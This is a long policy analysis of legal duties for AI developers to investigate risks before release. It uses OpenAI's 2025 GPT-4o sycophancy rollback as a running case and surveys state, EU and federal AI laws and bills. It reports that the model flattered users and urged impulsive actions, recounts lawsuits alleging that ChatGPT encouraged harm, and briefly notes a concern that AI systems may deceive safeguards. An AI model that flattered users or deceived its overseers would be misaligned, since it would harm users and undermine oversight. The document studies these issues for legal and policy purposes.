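# Duties to Investigate AI Risks Before Release: Deterrence and Process Cost

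## Duties to investigate and the rules they compete with

A duty to investigate, also called a due-diligence duty, is a legal obligation to make a reasonable effort to find risks before acting, whether or not anyone yet knows of a risk. Drug makers have had such a duty for decades, and legislators have begun to write similar duties for AI developers. The main alternative is a knowing-hazard rule, which makes a firm responsible only for dangers it knew about or recklessly disregarded. Two older rules compete with both. Courts in negligence cases apply an inquiry standard, which judges a firm by what it knew or would have learned from a reasonable investigation. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was.

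### One release under four rules

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and on Monday the company began to restore the previous version.

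Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release evaluation for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Yet staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged the behaviour. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and launched the update.

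If a user were harmed during those few days and sued, or if a regulator opened a case, the applicable rule would determine what the court or regulator had to establish.

| Rule | Question for the court or regulator | Position of a firm that never ran the relevant test |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Did the firm know that the model behaved dangerously? | Usually safe |
| Recklessness | Did the firm know of a substantial and unjustified risk, and release anyway? | Safe unless it already suspected the danger |
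| Inquiry standard | Did the firm know, or would a reasonable investigation have told it? | Exposed if a reasonable firm would have run the test |
| Strict liability | Did the release cause the harm? | Exposed, and just as exposed if it had tested |

OpenAI would probably win on actual knowledge, because its testers worried about tone and style and nobody had flagged sycophancy in the hands-on sessions. Recklessness is a closer question. Staff knew that sycophancy was a risk with this model and had heard doubts about this version, but jurors could reasonably disagree over whether that amounts to knowing of a substantial risk in this update.

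The inquiry standard is the hardest one for OpenAI. Two days of monitoring ordinary use revealed the fault, OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, and after the rollback the company began adding a sycophancy evaluation to its release process. Its lawyers would answer that the right test always looks obvious in hindsight.

Under strict liability the testing record is irrelevant, so the parties argue about causation and whether strict liability applies at all. Courts impose it on abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and to varying degrees on makers of defective products. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, found little case law on whether software is a "product" in this sense. The most common answer was no, except where a manufacturer builds it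 into a physical object. OpenAI likewise told a Florida federal court in October 2026 that ChatGPT cannot count as a product, as Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

Plaintiffs are already litigating these questions. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general announced separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that private plaintiffs brought more that week. Much of the argument in the private cases is about what the company knew or could have foreseen. A woman who sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it, and OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In a suit by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide,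 OpenAI's defences include "unforeseeable use" (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). The family of a woman who died after allegedly following a ChatGPT schedule for stopping her epilepsy medicine argues that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail" she needed, though the allegations are unproven and contested (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*).

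### Wilful blindness

The obvious weakness of a knowing-hazard rule is that a firm can satisfy it by not looking for hazards. Chosen ignorance means not testing, or not recording results, because the knowledge would hurt the firm. The doctrine of wilful blindness partly remedies this, since judges may treat a person who deliberately avoids confirming a probable fact as if that person knew it.

The US Supreme Court set out its test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011; full opinion on FindLaw), a dispute about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The fryer had no US patent markings because SEB had made it for a foreign market. Pentalpha then hired an attorney to check whether its design infringed any patent, without telling him it had copied SEB's fryer. He missed SEB's patent and wrote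 a letter clearing the product, and Pentalpha began selling it the same month. The law applied only to those who knew they were inducing infringement.

Eight of the nine justices upheld the verdict against Pentalpha. They required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. They meant this test to be narrower than recklessness. The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. The majority rejected that wording because a known risk falls short of a high probability and because indifference requires no active effort to stay ignorant.

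Wilful blindness therefore does not cover most untested products. OpenAI ran no sycophancy evaluation, but its account does not suggest that anyone thought the fault probable and avoided the evidence. It is less clear whether choosing to skip an easy check could itself be a deliberate action. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) suggests that a firm's choice not to run a fast, inexpensive query that would have cured its ignorance could support a finding of wilful blindness. A plaintiff would still have to prove that the firm believed the hazard was highly probable, and a firm that has never tested for a hazard will seldom be that sure of it.

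Justice Kennedy, dissenting, thought that even the narrow doctrine went too far. He wrote that wilful blindness is not knowledge, and that a person can see a high probability that something is so and still conclude that it is not. He also doubted that the wilfully blind are always as blameworthy as those who know, since their reasons for not looking may matter, and he wanted legislators to make that judgment. An AI statute whose application depends on what a developer "knew" leaves courts to resolve the same dispute unless its drafters settle it.

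Pentalpha had commissioned an investigation and received a document that cleared it. The majority could see no reason to hide the copying from the attorney except to create plausible deniability.

### Negligence, and the test as the missing precaution

A firm can be negligent simply because it failed to look for a risk. Judge Learned Hand stated the classic test for whether a precaution was required in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if the burden of the precaution (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the resulting loss (L).

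The precaution missing in that case was an attendant aboard the barge who would have noticed a leak. The barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose after a tug's crew had worked on the moorings, and she drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed her near the bottom. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat, but their crews did not know she was leaking because her attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours before she broke loose. Hand held that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight. The owner recovered in full for the collision, which the attendant could not have prevented, but had to bear a share of the loss from the sinking because an attendant aboard could have prevented it.

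A pre-release test does the job of the absent attendant, preventing harm only by alerting someone who can act. So when a court weighs a missing test, the relevant P is the probability of harm that the test would have averted, which requires that the fault exist, the test reveal it, and the firm respond. The negligence case is strong when a firm skipped a cheap test that would have caught a serious fault. Skipping a test does not support a negligence claim if the test would have missed the fault or the firm would have overridden the result, although overriding a warning may itself be negligent. With GPT-4o, OpenAI both lacked the relevant evaluation and discounted the human testers who had sensed something wrong.

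Hand put no figures on his three quantities, and courts rarely can, so his test is more useful for organising an argument than for producing an answer. Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that the test he applied differs somewhat from the one modern economists of law attribute to him.

US courts have said outright that manufacturers have a duty to test their products. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an insulation worker with asbestosis, a lung disease, sued asbestos companies, which argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to such workers until about 1968. The appeals court held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge and skill of an expert and must test its product, with research in proportion to the danger. Medical articles on asbestos had been appearing since before 1935, and the evidence tended to show that none of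 the defendants had ever tested their products' effects on insulation workers, so the jury was entitled to find the danger foreseeable. The successful claim was nominally one of strict liability, but the court said the standard in failure-to-warn cases is essentially similar to negligence. The name of a rule therefore does not always show which test a court will apply.

How far a firm must investigate is harder to say. In *Chapman Chemical Co. v. Taylor*, a case about the weedkiller 2,4-D, the majority held the manufacturer liable for consequences that nobody could have foreseen. One judge, writing separately, would have required only reasonably necessary tests, with more precaution for more dangerous goods. Otherwise, he objected, a company would be liable for failing to test its dust on the one plant in the world that the dust unexpectedly harmed.

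Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, makes a comparable distinction for AI. A developer could not excuse itself by pleading ignorance of a commonly used technique, or by following industry practice if the whole industry was careless. But a court would not expect it to adopt cutting-edge research that few practitioners use. A negligence case over GPT-4o might well depend on whether sycophancy testing in April 2025 was something a court would expect or was still cutting-edge research. Choi also thinks that a customary standard, like the one for doctors, may suit AI better while methods are still changing. Developers would then be liable for departing from an established practice in the field or for obviously unacceptable conduct. The drawback is that developers could all omit the same test and all avoid liability.

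### Three legal forms of the duty

In the cases above, courts impose the duty after an injury by deciding whether a reasonable firm would have investigated. They can do this for any hazard, including one that no rule-writer anticipated. But without an injury there is no claim, so a developer that tests nothing and injures no one pays nothing. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that even after an injury, the victim may be unable to trace it to a particular model, a judgment may take years or decades, and a company cannot pay more than it has.

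Legislators can instead require companies to investigate in advance and give a regulator the power to enforce the requirement. The EU's Digital Services Act does this for large online platforms. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission announced that it would examine whether the social network X had properly assessed and mitigated the risks of deploying the chatbot Grok. Users had been getting Grok to produce sexualised pictures of real people. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The investigation covers whether X submitted a specific risk assessment before deployment, which the Act requires when a new feature significantly changes a platform's risks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh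 probe into X over sexually explicit images*. The Commission can bring such a case without an injured plaintiff. It also treats assessing risks and mitigating them as separate obligations. Its preliminary findings against TikTok, summarised by the Society for Computers & Law in *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, address whether the company adequately assessed the risks of its video feed separately from whether it did enough to reduce them.

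A third possibility is a safe harbour, in which lawmakers protect a firm from liability if it completes specified investigative steps. A firm that declines loses the protection but isn't punished. Firms gain certainty, but they may stop at the last listed step. By default, US courts usually treat compliance with safety regulations as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that legislatures may change this, but urge them to be careful before they do.

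### Two claims about what the duty does

Supporters say that a duty to investigate makes firms find and fix dangers. This is a claim about deterrence, the reduction in unsafe conduct that a rule causes through expected penalties or damages. Critics say that the duty mainly makes firms produce documents. Their concern is process cost, the money, staff time and delay firms spend on complying, whether or not safety improves.

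Supporting the deterrence claim requires comparing firms under the duty with similar firms outside it, or the same firms before and after the duty took effect. If the duty deters, firms under it should test more, find hazards that the others miss, and delay, change or cancel releases as a result. Fewer injuries would be the best evidence, but rare disasters may never provide enough cases to compare. A count of reports filed would show only that firms obey the filing rule.

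The critics' view would gain support if compliance spending rose while testing, release decisions and harm stayed the same. The EU's Digital Services Act offers suggestive evidence. The European Commission's preliminary findings against Meta cite evidence that the risk from scam advertisements stayed largely the same across the company's first four annual risk reports for Facebook and Instagram, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, observe that the reports and audits do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. However, Meta can contest the findings, and nobody knows how many scams there would have been without the Act.

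A duty to investigate will probably produce some paperwork, because a dated report is easy to produce in court, while how hard a team looked for trouble is difficult to observe. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of accident liability, notes that a court cannot include in its standard of care anything it cannot observe, so a negligence rule gives firms too little reason to take unobservable precautions. Strict liability avoids this problem because the firm pays for the harm regardless of the care it took.

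Both claims can be true of the same law. A duty to investigate may only add cost for a careful developer, who writes up tests it would have run anyway, but lead a careless rival to run its first serious tests. Real investigation is also expensive, so a large compliance bill doesn't prove waste. The effect also depends on what the duty requires. OpenAI had already put its update through automated evaluations, a user trial and expert review. A law requiring those steps and a report on them would have added paperwork without changing the release, but a law requiring OpenAI to test for sycophancy and answer its testers' doubts before launch might have stopped it.

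## What current and proposed AI laws require a developer to find out

American states that regulate the most powerful AI models mostly let each developer design its own investigation, then require it to follow the plan it published. The European Union directly requires developers to investigate, and its new product liability rules make them liable for defects that the best available science could have found. Congress has passed no law on the subject, though members have proposed sending outside verifiers or government testers into the companies.

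Most of these rules cover only frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators usually identify them by the number of arithmetic operations used to train their models and by their revenue or spending. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Trigger | What the developer must find out | Who checks | Sanction | Status |
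|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Training above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500m revenue | Whether models reach danger thresholds it sets itself | State emergency office, attorney general | Up to $1m per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Department of Financial Services | Up to $1m, then $3m | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
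| EU AI Act, largest models | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Systemic risks, by evaluation and adversarial testing | European Commission | 3% of turnover, or €15m if higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Harm from a defective product | Nothing in advance, but discoverable defects count against it | Courts | Compensation | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
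| Texas AI governance act | Intent to cause listed harms | Nothing | Attorney general | Up to $200,000 per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn damage | Nothing specific, but must publish safety documents | Courts | Compensation, only for intent or recklessness | Stalled since May 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Training above 10²⁶ operations and $1bn of AI spending | Whether models reach its own thresholds, under federal minimum rules | Yearly auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest firms | Emergency order halting a model | Revised; not law |
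| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Enough to win approval | Independent verifiers, federal regulator | No approval, no release | Introduced; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal or external deployment | Whether the model meets government standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Civil penalties, blocked release | Discussion draft |

### California and New York

California's first attempt was stricter than its present law. Under SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to test them for potential harm, and the state attorney general could have sued if the technology hurt people. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, said in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI* (Myrow, 2024) that the bill would produce legal fees without making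 AI safer, because suppliers of a general-purpose technology could not know what the law required of them. Elon Musk defended the bill, arguing that AI should be regulated like any other product that is a potential risk to the public. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models regardless of how people used them.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the vetoed bill as a stricter version of SB 53. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), the new Act mainly requires covered developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before offering a new model to others, send catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents.

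None of the four is a list of tests. The framework has to explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it checks whether a model has reached them, and the developer must then do what the framework describes. Developers therefore face the least legal risk if they write vague frameworks, because a company that skips a test it promised to run breaks the law even if a rival that never promised that test can legally skip it.

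Some provisions have the opposite effect. According to the bill digest on CalMatters, large developers must describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus practices. A competitor or journalist can therefore see when a framework leaves out a common test. The Act also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

The definition of catastrophic risk also slightly resembles the inquiry standard. In an analysis of an earlier draft, California State Assembly staff described it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to very large property damage, which the Act puts at more than $1 billion. A risk can be foreseeable even if nobody at the company foresaw it. But the definition only determines what the framework must cover. The Act does not make a developer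 pay for a catastrophe on the ground that a reasonable test would have revealed the danger, so a victim would still have to bring an ordinary negligence claim.

The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, according to California Legislature (2025) staff. The industry lobby TechNet opposed an earlier draft unless legislators amended it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that supporters regard the Act as a first step towards transparency and that Newsom offered it as a blueprint for other states.

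New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators change it. She complained that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The law now closely tracks California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

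The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum first fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest of them and far less for the larger ones. A fine of that size will rarely decide whether a company releases a model, although an enforcement case could also harm the company through publicity or later lawsuits.

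Unlike California, New York gives its regulator broad authority to make rules as well as enforce them. That difference could matter more than the fines, because the regulator, the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, could later specify what an adequate investigation contains.

### Europe

Of the laws in the table now in force, only the EU's AI Act makes the investigation itself compulsory. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required suppliers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Suppliers must also assess and reduce the systemic risks their models could pose across the Union, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold,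 so these duties can apply even if nobody suspects a danger.

Most of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies may demonstrate compliance by signing it or by other means. Signatories agree to analyse four risks for every covered model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks that the particular model might pose, including ones regulators had not thought of. In most cases, they must bring in independent outside evaluators.

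The Commission can fine a supplier that breaches these duties intentionally or negligently, so a company can't excuse a breach by saying it didn't know about it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. Under California's Act, the same company could be fined at most $1 million per violation. The Commission has had the power to fine general-purpose model suppliers only since August 2026, so there is little enforcement to learn from.

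The Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and to test before sale. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, after an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The Commission had argued that it was unfair to expect companies to comply before the technical standards were ready.

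The EU's new Product Liability Directive relies on compensation instead. It applies to products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product, a question that OpenAI is still contesting in Florida. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove only a defect, harm and a causal link. The harm can be physical injury, medically recognised psychological damage, or damage to property or data.

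The Directive keeps a defence under which a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, while the product was under its control, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. According to the preamble, this means the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the particular firm knew. Suppose that OpenAI released another update like the GPT-4o one next year and a European user suffered a recognised psychological injury from it. To use this defence, the company would have to show that no accessible method could have found the fault, so pointing out that it had no sycophancy evaluation would not be enough. Showing this would be difficult if two days of monitoring were enough to reveal the fault.

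This is more demanding than negligence as Choi describes it, because accessible research can defeat the defence even if it is cutting-edge and few practitioners use it. Keeping poor records or withholding them does not help a firm either, because courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and they presume the product defective if it refuses. Member states may remove the defence, however, so it is not uniform across the Union.

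### Colorado, Texas and Illinois

Colorado enacted a broad duty of reasonable care for AI in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The duty applied to developers and users of "high-risk" systems and came with annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026). It was meant to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, not catastrophe. The governor and other leaders called for changes as soon as the bill became law. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), the legislature twice failed to agree on any, delayed the start to 30 June 2026, and then adopted a working group's proposal almost word for word. The firm's lawyers say the change removed "vague standards", the same objection Hochul raised in New York.

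Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reports that the new law focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions about people. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Because the original duty never applied, there is no evidence from Colorado about whether a general duty of care makes AI firms investigate.

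The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with intent to encourage self-harm or crime, discriminate unlawfully, or violate constitutional rights, among other things. Unequal results alone do not prove intent, so a developer that never checks for discrimination faces less legal risk than one that finds it and does nothing.

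The Texas legislature did give firms one reason to look for violations. A firm has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, such as an adversarial exercise, or through an internal review while following a recognised risk-management framework. The attorney general must also allow 60 days to fix a violation before suing. But a firm that acts without intent does not violate the Act, so it does not need the defence. Texas holds regular legislative sessions only in odd-numbered years, so the first ordinary chance to amend the Act comes in January 2027.

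Illinois legislators considered SB 3444, a bill that would protect developers from liability for "critical harms". According to the synopsis on the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026) page, a developer would qualify if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

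SB 3444 combines a knowing-hazard rule with a safe harbour. It would remove the negligence claim over a missing test for the largest disasters, where that claim matters most, and a developer that had skipped the test would seldom know enough to be reckless. Following EU rules to qualify for the safe harbour is better because those rules require a developer to investigate, but a developer could choose to publish its own documents instead.

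Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI backed SB 3444 and its rival Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while keeping the technology available to people and businesses. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Two law professors also criticized the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University observed that fault usually does not matter when companies engage in highly dangerous activities, and Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get near-total protection in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement.

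Anthropic supported another bill, SB 3261. It would require developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection and to report incidents, and would make them liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Munis describes this liability as depending on causation, not on what the developer knew. Because the liability rule covers only harm to children, the bill's main contribution for a catastrophe is the published plan and the reporting system.

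The Illinois Senate returned SB 3444 to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026. Illinois has since enacted a law based on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups this law with those of California and New York.

### The Senate's "duty of care"

In September 2026 a broad federal duty looked close. Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that it might appear within a week. The next day Reuters (2026) reported that developers would have a "duty of care" to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government might be able to block an unsafe release, subject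 to challenge in federal court, and states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on certain AI risks.

Three days later, Reuters (2026) added that the commerce secretary could demand evidence of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors to test products. Its reporters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean, so it was unclear whether a company would have to look for dangers or only deal with those it already knew about. A court could not settle that question without the bill's text, and Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that no text was public.

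A coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the Senate on 16 September asking for government-set standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to set stricter rules. The signatories argued that under voluntary disclosure, companies reveal only what they choose to. President Trump disagreed, saying that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, so he was unlikely to sign such a bill even if the senators agreed to it.

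The promised bill did not appear on schedule. In a November opinion column, *Legislation to control AI is promising*, Kyler (2026) still described the three senators as negotiating. On 4 December, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, and the senators' proposal was not among them. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January.

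### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who evaluates the models and what standard they use.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first proposed the FRONTIER Act. Like California's law, the July 2026 text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) covers "foreseeable and material" risk and requires a published framework, but it adds federal minimum requirements for that framework. A developer would have to set thresholds, assess each model against them, use the results in deciding whether to release the model or use it internally, and have a third party assess the risk.

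Each large developer would also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, a licensed "independent verification organization" would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. This second review addresses the main weakness of the state laws, which is that a company can comply by following a poor plan.

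Under the FRONTIER text, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This resembles Learned Hand's test, except that it weighs the remaining risk against the model's whole benefit instead of the burden of a further precaution. A very useful model could therefore pass even if an easy precaution would make it safer.

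A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved fell short, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers good reason to investigate thoroughly, but also reason to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which could make the serious ones harder to notice.

Much of the argument over FRONTIER has been about state law. The original bill would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI judged FRONTIER's forerunner the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance, because it would displace so much state law.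 Trahan's revision, which Obernolte has not formally joined, would displace only weaker state rules. Hashim and colleagues consider the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Under a licensing system like this, a developer cannot lawfully release an untested model, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant of the risks. The developer must also produce evidence in advance, whereas in a negligence case the victim must produce it afterwards. Verifiers would do the testing instead of government staff, as under FRONTIER.

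The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go further on testing and liability. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and public use, and models would have to meet government standards. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so lack of intent would not be a defense. Representative Celeste Maloy, the bill's only Republican backer, says developers should "show they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the bill's measures would start 18 months after enactment.

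Anthropic has circulated a competing draft. It would require testing and regular review by registered outside evaluators, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The draft would also override some state laws. Bullock called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026).

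Opponents of such legislation object to its cost as well as its principle. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a guest commentary on state proposals, warned of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of safety, and argued that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs that smaller firms could not. The thresholds in the federal bills partly address the concern about smaller firms, which do not spend $1 billion on AI, but they do not address the concern about paperwork. Kyler also doubts that the safeguards would work, because AI systems may be deceptive enough to defeat them.

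### Proposals to make developers pay

Trahan has also released a draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, Wu reported on 7 October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). It would create a right to sue over hacking by AI agents, programs that act without constant human direction, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A right to sue gives developers a reason to look for hazards but doesn't specify any test. The strength of that reason depends on what the victim must prove.

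The AI Agent Accountability Act, a Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, may not require developers to investigate whether their agents can hack. Developers would be liable if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards when they "knew, or had reason to know" that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of US law, a person has "reason to know" a fact if information they already have would lead a sensible person to infer it. Only "should know" implies a duty to find out. If courts read the bill that way, a developer with no test results and no warning signs could escape liability. Replacing "had reason to know" with "should have known" would close this gap.

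An earlier Republican draft, Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act of March 2026, would have imposed a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, allowed negligence and strict liability claims, and fined advanced developers at least $1 million a day for refusing federal evaluations, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

Other proposals would rely on government review or executive certification. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine a model before release, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. A framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal would require companies to identify and prevent systemic risks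 and executives to certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). An executive who sincerely believes a false statement does not commit perjury, so certification would be a weak safeguard without the duty to identify risks.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give the government early access to their models and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, MeriTalk reported. Even so, according to AFP, Washington forced Anthropic that month to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

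The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with the president on 29 September, adds outside checks. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that hires a lenient auditor breaks no law.

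## Economic models of liability and the incentive to look for risks

Economists who study accident law usually assume that, under any given rule, a firm chooses the option with the lowest expected cost. On that assumption, whether a developer tests an AI model depends on who pays for the harm from an undiscovered hazard, how often they pay, and how much money they have. Developers also care about their reputations and about not hurting people, so these economic models are better for judging the direction of a rule's effect than for predicting what a particular company will do.

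### A $20 million test

Suppose a developer is about to release a model (all figures are invented). There is a 10% chance that the model has a hazard that would do $2bn of harm to outsiders if it isn't fixed before release. A perfect test for the hazard costs $20m, and fixing it costs $300m, including the cost of delay.

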